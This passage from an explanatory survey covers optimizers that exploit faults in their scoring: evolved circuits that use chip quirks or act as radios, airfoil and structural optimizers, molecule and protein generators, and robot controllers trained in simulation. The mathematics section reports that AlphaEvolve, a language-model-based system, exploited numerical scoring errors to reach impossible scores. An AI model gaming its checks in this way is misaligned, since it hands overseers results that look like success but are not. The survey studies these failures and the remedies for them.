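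Thompson thought that the unconnected cells probably affected their immediate neighbors, possibly through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish either route. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), a later paper on a related experiment, reports that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analog property, "possibly parasitic capacitance". Parasitic capacitance is the unintended storage of small amounts of charge between neighboring conductors.

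Popular accounts make the unconnected cells sound more important than Thompson's paper does. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* describes a circuit of 37 cells, five of them disconnected, that could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson's paper gives a total of 32 cells and reports a severe effect for only one of the unconnected ones.

### Other temperatures and another part of the chip

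During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. The task did not specify a boundary between the two tones, but the circuit had one, with a wide margin on both sides.

Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which the population had evolved. At 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped briefly to zero, and at 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone showed brief pulses of 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only by the behavior of its own components, which changes with temperature.

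Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit performed worse, though another member worked perfectly.

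Damn Interesting also reports that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. Thompson expected that problem, but the 7 percent loss came from moving the circuit within one chip.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal with no input. Engineers usually set its frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip.

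He built an "evolvable motherboard", a board on which a computer can connect plug-in components in any combination by opening and closing switches. Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), put the number of switches at about 1,500. For this experiment, the components were ten transistors, and the target frequency was 25 kHz. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

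where a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. If f was 60 Hz or less, only a counted. Layzell chose that cutoff so that the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 Hz, would not pass for oscillation.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early populations offered almost no oscillation to select for. Layzell rewarded signal strength instead, even when the signal was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators, which came within 1 percent of the target frequency with a signal of at least 100 millivolts.

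Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, their signals measured only 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Each scoring test lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long to earn a good score.

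A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance by bringing a hand close to circuits that were not oscillating. In many of them, the output voltage rose and stayed up while the person remained there, unless the person was grounded.

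Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) retold the experiment as the story of a circuit that "cheated" by becoming a radio. Layzell told the magazine that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor". The story is broadly accurate, but half the runs produced real oscillators, and the radio circuits were too weak and unsteady to count as successes.

Replacing the transistors in the real oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again with the iron on or off once the computer reloaded them, but only if it set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed when he disconnected it.

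### Why a simulation would have missed the radio

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation. Whoever writes the simulation has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor. They also have to leave out whatever they consider irrelevant, which for an oscillator would include the computers across the room, or the program would take too long to run. The search can then combine the simulated stimuli in new ways, but it can't produce a sensor that responds to a stimulus that was left out.

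They know of only one earlier device that acquired a sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed electric currents through a dish of iron solution, and metal threads grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded useful behavior by supplying more current. In about half a day, the threads grew into an "ear" that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Other dishes came to respond to magnetism or acidity. Like the motherboard, Pask's device was a physical object whose parts had no fixed role and reacted to many kinds of stimulus.

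The argument is about what a designer would include in a simulation before seeing the result. Once Layzell knew about the oscilloscope, he could simulate it as a resistor, and the simulated circuit worked. But even with hindsight, a simulation of one of the real oscillators did not oscillate, although it included all the parasitic capacitance that the researchers expected to find.

Simulated candidates can also use things that nobody listed, as Sims's twitching swimmers did, but what they used were errors in the simulator. Replacing the simulator with a physical test removes those errors but enlarges the search space, because a candidate can now use anything in the room that affects it. In these experiments, that included the power supply, the measuring equipment and the order in which the switches closed.

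### A correct score under unstated conditions

Feldt's aircraft brakes earned perfect scores because the simulator miscalculated the forces. The Sussex experiments had no such error because they used voltages and frequencies measured on real circuits.

The radio was still an exploit, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal. The score was at fault because it rewarded amplified noise and covered only 2 milliseconds. Thompson's circuit is harder to classify. It did the intended task in a way that delighted him, and he had removed the usual design rules in the hope of finding such solutions. But a manufacturer who needed the same design to work on a million chips would have rejected it.

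A laboratory test measures a circuit only under the conditions at the time, including the chip used, its temperature and the equipment nearby. Testing under other conditions as well can eliminate circuits that work only under the original ones. Thompson's results fit this. His final circuit worked across the range of about 10 degrees that occurred during evolution, but it performed worse when he moved it to a different position on the chip, which had stayed fixed throughout evolution.

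### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson's paper describes a plan to test every candidate on about ten chips of the same type, taken from different batches, held at different temperatures and run with varied supply voltages. A configuration that relied on a quirk of one chip would fail on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that Thompson called the resulting apparatus the Evolvatron. Thompson described his approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and developed it further with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Researchers who train robots in simulation apply the same remedy when they randomize the simulator.

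A circuit's overall score depends on how the designer combines its scores on the ten chips. One that works perfectly on nine chips and not at all on the tenth scores 90 percent if the designer averages the scores, but zero if the designer uses the lowest.

Testing on several chips also doesn't protect against a condition that they all share. Ten motherboards in Layzell's laboratory would have picked up signals from the same computers, so a circuit that acted as a radio could have passed the test on every one. To detect the problem, he would have had to move some of the boards to another room or switch the computers off, and he had no reason to do either until he knew about the radio signals. Thompson acknowledged that he couldn't expose circuits to every combination of conditions, but he hoped to make it easier for evolution to find general solutions than specialized ones.

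General solutions lose some of the advantages of specialized ones. Thompson's circuit was small because it could use every property of its particular chip, and Bird and Layzell warn that constraining evolution gives up the possible benefits of unconventional design. Another option is to let circuits specialize and evolve them again when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this approach for spacecraft electronics that may have to work below −220°C or above 470°C, where an engineer can't replace a failing part.

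### The method on modern chips

Experiments like Thompson's became impractical when Xilinx discontinued the chip he had used. Its successors had secret or encrypted configuration formats, so researchers no longer knew which bit controlled which part of the chip. The reverse-engineered format of another inexpensive chip, the Lattice iCE40, was presented at a Hamburg conference in 2015, and Whitley and colleagues used it to revive the method.

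Whitley and colleagues evolved circuits on a block of 96 cells, again without a clock. One task was to produce pulses at a target frequency, and the score depended only on how close the number of pulses in one second was to the target. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations. On an oscilloscope, its output was a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce a steady rhythm. The score also didn't measure the spacing of the pulses, so an irregular circuit with the right total scored as well as a regular one.

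They then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz with a different signal strength. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero. After being cooled to 7°C, the chip had to warm up for several minutes before the circuit worked.

For comparison, a simple hand-designed oscillator, a loop of cells that trigger one another in sequence, ran at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz on four chips, a spread of about 6 percent. The chips therefore differed only slightly in speed, but the evolved circuit depended so heavily on these or similar differences that it failed on two of the three new chips.

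This replicates the method and its sensitivity to the chip and its temperature. It does not yet cover Thompson's most famous result, the tone discriminator, which Whitley and colleagues were still working on in March 2021. Other researchers have taken the approach beyond conventional chips. EEJournal's *Designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* describes a device made of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometers across and acting as a transistor. Artificial evolution configures the network to produce the desired output, and its makers don't know exactly how the particles connect.

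## Design optimizers in engineering, chemistry and mathematics

Thompson and Layzell could test every circuit on real hardware because each test took seconds and damaged nothing. Engineers can't build thousands of trial wings or bridges, so they usually optimize inside a simulator. Some of the resulting exploits are so common that engineers have named them and developed standard ways to prevent them.

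### Checkerboards

The lace bracket in the opening example has a real counterpart in topology optimization, a method for deciding where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. Suppose a program divides a flat panel into small squares, has enough material to fill half of them, and searches for the layout that deforms least under a load. In parts of the result, solid and empty squares may alternate like those on a chessboard. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) surveys this checkerboard problem and the ways to avoid it.

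A checkerboard cut from sheet metal would have almost no stiffness, because its squares would meet only at their corners. The simplest simulators greatly overestimate its stiffness because they calculate movement only at the corners of each square and assume that the edges stay straight. When a load stretches the whole pattern evenly, two solid squares that share a corner pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the corner moves exactly as it would in a solid sheet. Each solid square therefore resists stretching as strongly as it would in that sheet.

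Half the squares are solid, so the simulator gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of a solid sheet in every direction. No real layout with half the material can match that. Parallel strips, for example, have half the stiffness along their length but almost none across it.

One remedy is to improve the model by using elements with extra points along their edges. The extra points let the edges bend, which makes corner contacts less stiff. Long, Loveday and Groenwold (2009) studied how the type of element affects the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard. Adding a point to the middle of every edge roughly triples the number of points in a large panel, so each test takes longer.

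Another remedy is to filter the design before testing it. Bourdin (2001) describes the basic idea as replacing an irregular function with a smoothed version. In the panel, a filter could replace each square's density with the average over the three-by-three block centered on it. In a checkerboard, that block contains five solid squares if its center is solid and four if its center is empty. The simulator then receives a nearly uniform gray panel with densities of 5/9 and 4/9.

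Gray squares score badly because programs commonly make intermediate densities inefficient, for example by making stiffness proportional to the cube of density. The filtered checkerboard would then have about 13 percent of a solid sheet's stiffness instead of 50 percent.

The filter changes the search space so that no proposal can produce a checkerboard in the design that the simulator tests. It can deal with a second problem described in Sigmund and Petersson's survey, which is that the same task can give qualitatively different designs when the program uses smaller squares. A filter that always averages over 5 mm, for example, limits how fine the details can be, however small the squares are. Bourdin proves that the filtered problem has at least one solution if the filter meets some weak conditions. The filter also excludes thin struts that would have worked in reality.

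Neither remedy changes the objective, which is still stiffness for a given amount of material.

### Columns that buckle in two ways

A different structural problem arises because simulated parts are often perfectly straight and flat. A thin-walled column can buckle by bowing as a whole or by its walls crumpling. An optimizer can raise the failure load by moving material to resist whichever would happen first, so it tends to bring the two failure loads together.

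Real columns have small dents and bends. When the two failure loads are nearly equal, the two kinds of buckling can reinforce each other, and a small imperfection may make the column collapse well below the calculated load. The engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned about this in their 1974 paper *Dangers of Structural Optimization*. Designers can add imperfections to the model or require a gap between the two failure loads.

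### Airfoils with one, two and six bumps

None of the collected case reports compares a narrow score with a broader one in the same search, though *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) comes close. Drela had used traditional methods in 1987 to design an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He later tried to improve it with an optimizer.

Drela first minimized drag at a single lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and airspeed. With 40 adjustable shape parameters and no geometric requirements, the optimizer soon produced an airfoil that nobody could build. Drela added requirements for the thickness at two places and for the angles of the front and rear edges. He also had to constrain the airfoil's tendency to pitch nose-down, because the optimizer kept increasing it, which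 would have made the wing heavier.

The optimizer then cut drag at the chosen lift by 13 percent. But as Drela gave it more shape parameters, the range of lift over which the new airfoil beat the original shrank to almost nothing.

The optimizer had put a bump on the airfoil that filled a bubble of slow air, which adds drag. The bubble forms where the smooth layer of air next to the surface separates from it, becomes turbulent and reattaches farther back. When the lift changes, the bubble moves and the bump is in the wrong place. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump and forms an even larger bubble. At higher lift, friction rises quickly and the wing soon stalls.

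Drela then scored the average drag at two and at six lift coefficients, giving more weight to the higher ones:

| Lift coefficients scored | Free shape parameters | Bumps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Worse than the original in practice |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Still worse, but less so |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, apart from the effects of the bumps |

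All three designs used the same starting airfoil, flow simulator and geometric requirements. The airfoils improved as the objective broadened. The number of shape parameters also rose, but by Drela's account this should have given the optimizer more room for exploits. There were only three designs, but among them a broader objective led to fewer bad results even though the search was otherwise no more restricted.

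Drela blames the way he posed the problem, since the optimizer solved it correctly. He writes that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six-bump airfoil.

### How many conditions to score

From these results Drela proposes a rule for obtaining smooth shapes:

number of operating points sampled = O(number of design parameters).

The number of conditions at which a shape is scored has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of shape parameters. With more parameters, the optimizer can create smaller features and so exploit smaller details of the airflow. The scored conditions must then be closer together, so that a bump that helps at one condition lowers the score at the next. With enough conditions, the bumps should merge into a smooth surface.

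The rule is a hypothesis and doesn't specify the exact ratio of operating points to parameters. The six-point design had one operating point for every 15 parameters, which was too few to remove the bumps. With one point per parameter, it would need 90 operating points, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of points.

Each new shape parameter enlarges the search space, so a designer who adds parameters along with requirements may have no better control than before. Drela therefore recommends using as few free parameters as possible. Limiting surface curvature also reduces the number that are effectively free. He acknowledges that the right number is unclear and that too few could exclude much better designs.

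Drela's second example was an airfoil for faster aircraft, optimized at Mach 0.74, or 74 percent of the speed of sound. He first constrained the thickness at a single point, but the airfoil became too thin across the rest of the wing's main structural box, so he limited the average strain across the box instead. Drag then fell by 37 percent at Mach 0.74 but rose considerably at lower speeds. Optimizing at four speeds gave what he considered an attractive improvement, although a slight bump remained for each speed.

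Engineers can also set requirements for a design's performance under other conditions. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes minimizing drag at one speed while limiting it at another, which avoided an increase in drag at lower speeds. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* reports using 18 operating points and still finding at least two locally optimal airfoils, neither of which could be improved by a small change.

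### Molecules that please one model

Drug designers often use a model learned from data to estimate the probability that a molecule will be active against a chosen target, such as a protein involved in a disease. A program called a generator then proposes molecules that raise the estimate. The objective is a single number, but the generator can vary any part of the molecule, including parts that affect the prediction without affecting the real activity.

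Renz and colleagues tested for this in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). They split a set of molecules with known activity into two parts and trained three models:

- The *optimization model* learned from the first part, and its score guided the generator.
- The *model-control model* also learned from the first part, but it played no role in guiding the generator.
- The *data-control model* learned from the second part.

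If a molecule scores well only with the optimization model, its high score probably comes from a quirk of that model. If it also scores well with the model-control model but not with the data-control model, the score probably comes from a quirk of the first set of data.

As the generators ran, the optimization score rose, but the two control scores ended below it on average and sometimes fell. A later paper, *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the results with three generators and three drug targets, with ten runs of each generator.

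The later paper also questions how much of the gap comes from the generators. It examines the 5 percent of molecules with the highest optimization scores in a separate test set that contained no generated molecules. It reports that their similarities to the two halves of the training data show a bias that existed before any optimization.

The optimizer's curse can also produce a gap between the two scores on its own, because a second, independent estimate of a winning candidate will on average be lower than the one that made it win. A control score that stays below the optimization score is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. The evidence is stronger if the control score falls while the optimization score rises, because the search is then making the molecules worse by the control model's estimate.

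Renz and colleagues suggest stopping the generator once the control scores stop rising. This limits optimization pressure and leaves the objective, the search space and the optimization model unchanged. But it requires setting aside data that could have made the optimization model more accurate, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce. The control scores are also only predictions, so they can't establish whether a molecule would work in a laboratory.

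### Proteins designed by running a predictor backwards

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Designers can run the process in reverse by adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold2 confidently predicts the structure they want. The search may find a sequence that gets a confident prediction but would not fold that way.

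BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. It adjusts each sequence to improve AlphaFold2's prediction of the protein and target together. A different program then rewrites the parts of the sequence away from the contact surface. BindCraft predicts the structure again with a version of AlphaFold2 trained on single proteins. It rejects candidates if this prediction has low confidence or if they do badly in Rosetta, a program that estimates the physical forces in and between proteins.

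These filters add requirements after the search but don't change the score that guides it. The two versions of AlphaFold2 have similar architectures and overlapping training data, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Rosetta's errors are more likely to differ from theirs because it uses a different method. In laboratory tests, 10 to 100 percent of the designs worked, depending on the target.

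### Impossible scores in mathematics

Even when a mathematical objective is exact, a computer often has to approximate it, and an optimizer can exploit the errors. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs, scores the results and builds on the best ones. It matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several. It also exploited faults in the scoring, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

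In their first problem, the task was to find a function f with the highest possible value of

(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

The top line is the area under the product of f and a shifted copy of itself, using the shift that makes this area smallest. Mathematicians had already found functions that score about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that had an impossibly high score.

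The scoring program estimated areas numerically, from the function's height at a limited number of points. For example, if it checked the height at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else would appear to have an area of 1, although its true area is 0. Drela's optimizer also tailored its designs to the sampled points. His simulator calculated the drag at those points correctly, and the fault lay in scoring so few of them, whereas the scoring program here calculated the area itself incorrectly.

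Georgiev and colleagues would now narrow the search space to step functions with a limited height and steps of a fixed width, whose areas a program can calculate exactly. They didn't rerun this problem, but the same restriction worked well on several similar ones.

### A score that can only be too harsh

Another problem concerned graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of the pairs. The goal was to find the smallest possible fraction of triples that form triangles, given the fraction of pairs that have a line. A graph with lines between half the pairs can have practically no triangles, but with lines between two-thirds of the pairs, at least about 22.2 percent of the triples must form triangles.

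AlphaEvolve had to find 100 graphs that traced the curve of these minimum values. The first scoring rule plotted the graphs as points, joined neighboring points with straight lines and rewarded a smaller area under the lines. But the true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it. At 60 percent, for example, the line between the two graphs just described gives 13.3 percent, while the true minimum is about 14.2 percent. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got a smaller area than any correct answer could have.

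The researchers replaced the straight lines with a rule based on two facts about the true curve: it never falls as lines are added to the graph, and its slope is never more than 3. From each point, the rule draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and it counts only the area below all of these lines. With just the two graphs above, it gives 22.2 percent at 60 percent. That is much too high, but a program can lower it only by finding a better graph. Because the new boundary can never pass below the true curve, AlphaEvolve could no longer get an impossible score, and it converged on the correct solution.

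This fix replaced a scoring rule that could overrate or underrate a set of graphs with one that can only underrate it. Pessimism, which ranks candidates by a low estimate of their value, works on the same principle.

### Other ways to tighten a check

The researchers also made changes in other problems, some of them as precautions:

| Task | Weak point | Change | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
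| Find a function that stops being negative as close to zero as possible | Rounding errors can hide a negative stretch | Slower arithmetic with exact fractions | Model |
| Make seven infinitely long cylinders all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit rounding errors | Count contacts only inside a cube 100 units wide | Search space |
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others | Moving corners very close together can improve the score | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side | Objective |
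| Place points and lines so that they meet as often as possible | Rounding makes it uncertain whether a point is exactly on a line | Allow only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts | Search space |

The last restriction also excludes some legitimate arrangements, because not every pattern of points and lines fits on a whole-number grid.

A correct calculation can also be misleading when it covers unrepresentative cases. In another problem, the researchers wanted a construction that works well for ever-larger primes, and they scored it on a selection of primes. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found examples slightly better than the best known general bound. The researchers concluded that the advantage arose because the examples were relatively small, and that it would become negligible for much larger primes.

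Accurate checks can be slow, so a search may use a quick check and leave the slow one until the end. For a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues used a coarse set of test points during the search and a finer set afterwards. For one construction, they used two other AI systems to produce a proof and translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof for a similar construction in four dimensions was too difficult to translate, so they checked it by hand.

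Other groups also rely on automatic checks. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of difficult problems. Deterministic verifiers check the proposed solutions, always giving the same solution the same result. This rules out lucky scores but not mistakes in the verifier. The straight-line rule for graphs, for example, would also have given the same wrong area every time. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another paper that uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to ensure that "scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

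An unexpected score can reveal a mistake in the designer's reasoning. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfy a certain inequality about polynomials. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but it failed to rule out some of them. When they examined the polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They proposed two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

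## Measured transfer from simulation to real robots

Georgiev and colleagues could often replace an approximate score with an exact one, but nobody can write an exact simulator of a robot. Learning on a real robot is slow, and a half-trained controller can break the machine or hurt somebody. Researchers therefore usually train controllers in simulation and load them onto the robot afterward. They can measure the simulator's error for a given controller by comparing its performance in simulation with its performance on the robot.

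That difference in performance is the *reality gap*. Usage varies. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the authors call it the *performance gap*:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected score of policy π. They keep "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. For example, real robot limbs bend and vibrate under load, but most simulators treat them as perfectly rigid. Aljalbout and colleagues think that nobody can remove all these differences, and that nobody needs to. Policies trained in simulation have walked four-legged robots over difficult ground and beaten human champions at drone racing.

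### Inaccuracy and exploitation

Some simulator errors can harm any controller, whether an engineer wrote it or a search found it. For example, a robot's battery voltage drops when its motors draw a lot of power, which lowers the torque they can produce. Simulators rarely include this, so a controller that calls for sudden acceleration may perform worse on the real robot than in simulation.

In other cases the search selects for the simulator's errors. The bracket search, for example, favored the odd shapes because the simulator was least accurate about them.

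Either ordinary simulator inaccuracy or exploitation of the simulator's errors can produce a high score in simulation and a low one on the robot, so a single measurement can't distinguish them. Researchers can compare the selected controllers with ones that no search selected in that simulator, such as hand-written controllers that move at a similar speed. Ordinary inaccuracy should lower both groups' scores by about the same amount, so a larger drop among the selected controllers suggests exploitation. Researchers can also test controllers from several stages of training on the robot. If the real score falls while the simulated score is still rising, the search has probably begun to exploit the simulator. Sometimes researchers can work out how a controller functions and check whether it depends on the simulator's error.

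### Too little noise and too much

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) reports two failures that the researchers explained in this way. The work was done at the University of Sussex, where Thompson and Layzell evolved their circuits. The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and can also measure light. Jakobi and colleagues fitted their simulator's equations to measurements of the real robot, then evolved small neural networks that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds.

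One task was to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The score was

V × (1 − √D),

where V is the total speed of the wheels and D is how much more one wheel turned than the other over the trial. An earlier team had also scored distance from objects. Jakobi and colleagues dropped that term because a robot in such a cluttered arena has to avoid objects if it is to go fast and straight. The narrower score worked because the arena supplied the missing requirement. In the other task, the robot had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

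The researchers compared three levels of random error in the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They ran the search five times at each level for each task. Then they loaded the evolved networks onto the robot and judged, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulation:

| Simulated noise | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking light |
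|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These averages are weak evidence on their own, because the scores are the researchers' subjective judgments and differ by up to 5 points within a group of five. The individual failures are more informative than the averages.

One network, evolved without noise to avoid obstacles, always turned the simulated robot exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the room forever. On the real robot, no two turns were quite the same. The network ignored one side of the robot, so the robot ran into things once it strayed from its path.

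Controllers can also transfer poorly when the simulation has too much noise, though this is less obvious. One light seeker, evolved with double noise, used two sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, the sensors received too little light to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings enough to move the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the rear wall. Its behavior scored 7 out of 10 in simulation, but the match between its simulated and real behavior scored only 2.

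The other four light seekers evolved with double noise scored 6 or 7 for their match. All five came from the same inaccurate simulator, so the inaccuracy alone doesn't explain the failure. This controller needed the extra noise, and in an accurate simulator the search would not have favored it.

Two of the researchers had earlier suggested that adding more noise than they measured might help, because a controller that copes with it should also cope with other faults in the simulator. The results give that idea only limited support. Simple random noise seemed to make up for some details the simulator left out, such as differences between individual sensors, but doubling the noise gave the search something new to exploit.

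### Agreement with reality as a second objective

The team that had scored distance from objects also evolved controllers for a Khepera in simulation. These controllers transferred badly to the real robot, but a few more generations of evolution on it produced successful ones. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes another way to combine simulation with real tests, the transferability approach, which gives the optimizer information about the simulator's limits. A *transferability function* estimates, from a description of a candidate, how well the simulation matches reality for that candidate. The search then optimizes both the task score and this estimate.

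Suppose a search for walking gaits has found these four, with invented numbers:

| Gait | Simulated distance in 10 seconds | Estimated match with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Slide | 1.2 m | 20% |
| Trot | 0.9 m | 85% |
| Crawl | 0.4 m | 95% |
| Limp | 0.3 m | 60% |

A search for distance alone returns the slide. A search for both distance and a close match between simulation and the real robot discards a gait only if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. It discards the limp, because the crawl goes farther and matches better, and keeps the slide, the crawl and the trot. The designer would probably choose the trot.

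The task score still has to be one of the objectives, because a robot that never moves behaves the same in simulation and reality and so has a performance gap of zero.

This approach broadens the objective without changing the search space. The search can still find the slide, but the slide no longer automatically ranks best. The estimate must come from a limited number of real tests, so it may be wrong about gaits unlike those tested, and a strong search could exploit those errors too.

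Researchers could also test for exploitation by running the same search in the same simulator with and without the second objective, then trying the results on the robot. The simulator's inaccuracies would be identical in both runs, so a consistent difference in the gap between simulated and real performance would have to come from which candidates the search selected.

### What randomizing a simulator removes

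Domain randomization makes some exploits score badly without requiring real tests during training. Suppose a robot arm has to move a box 12.7 cm across a table. It could shove the box at 1 m/s and let it slide, or push it steadily all the way. A box that starts sliding at speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shoved box therefore slides 12.7 cm if μ = 0.4, 25.5 cm if μ = 0.2 and 6.4 cm if μ = 0.8. If the simulator always uses 0.4, the shove scores as well as the steady push and takes less time. If friction varies between 0.2 and 0.8, the shove usually misses and the steady push scores better.

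The objective is the same in both cases. Randomization removes solutions that rely on one value of a parameter by lowering their average score. It can't remove solutions that work only because every simulator in the set omits some effect, such as the weakness of edge-only contacts in the bracket example.

Randomization also underlies the 2019 stopping rule of Muratore and colleagues, mentioned earlier. The rule compares the candidate policy θc with the best policy for a sample of n simulators:

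estimated gap = max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θc),

where Ĵₙ is the average score across the sample. If the candidate averages 80 points and the best policy for those simulators averages 95, the estimated gap is 15. On average, the estimate is at least as large as the candidate's true shortfall, and it decreases as n grows. Training stops once the estimate is small enough.

Policies trained entirely in randomized simulation worked without further training on both real robots tested. One robot balances a ball on a plate, and the other balances a pole on a moving cart.

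### Pushing boxes with hidden contents

Randomization makes the policy more cautious, because one policy has to work for every value in the range. The steady push is slower than a well-judged shove. A policy that could estimate the friction from the box's first movements would not have to be so cautious.

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested such *context-aware* policies on a real Franka Emika Panda arm. The arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In training, the simulator varied the box's mass from 0.1 to 1 kg and its friction with the table and the tool. A harder version also varied the box's center of mass. The baseline was an ordinary policy trained with the same randomization.

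Each context-aware policy had a second network that summarized recent movements. The researchers trained this network in one of three ways: to report the true physical values, to help predict what would happen next, or simply to improve the policy's score. They trained each type of policy three times. Each real-world test covered three table surfaces and four boxes with different contents, with five attempts at each combination. The table gives average success rates:

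| Policy | Fixed center, simulated | Fixed center, real | Varied center, simulated | Varied center, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Context: physical values | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Context: prediction | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Context: policy's score | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

On the robot, the prediction method outperformed ordinary randomization by 9 and 16 percentage points in the two versions. The other two methods had no real advantage over ordinary randomization when the center of mass varied, although one of the three training runs for the last method had failed even in simulation.

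Context did not eliminate the drop in performance from simulation to the real robot. When the center of mass varied, the ordinary policy lost 36 points and the prediction method lost 30. The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 g, well inside the training range, so unfamiliar weights don't explain the loss. Friction might explain it, since Iannotta and colleagues note that it is hard to measure on a real robot, and so might effects that the simulator left out.

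The ranking of the policies suggests ordinary simulator inaccuracy rather than exploitation. By average reward, the four policies ranked the same in simulation and on the robot when the center of mass varied. When it was fixed, only second and third place switched. If the policies with the highest simulated scores had exploited the simulator more than the others, they should have dropped in the ranking. But all four were trained in the same simulator, so they could all have exploited the same fault to a similar extent. A hand-written pushing program would have been a useful comparison because it would not have been trained in the simulator.

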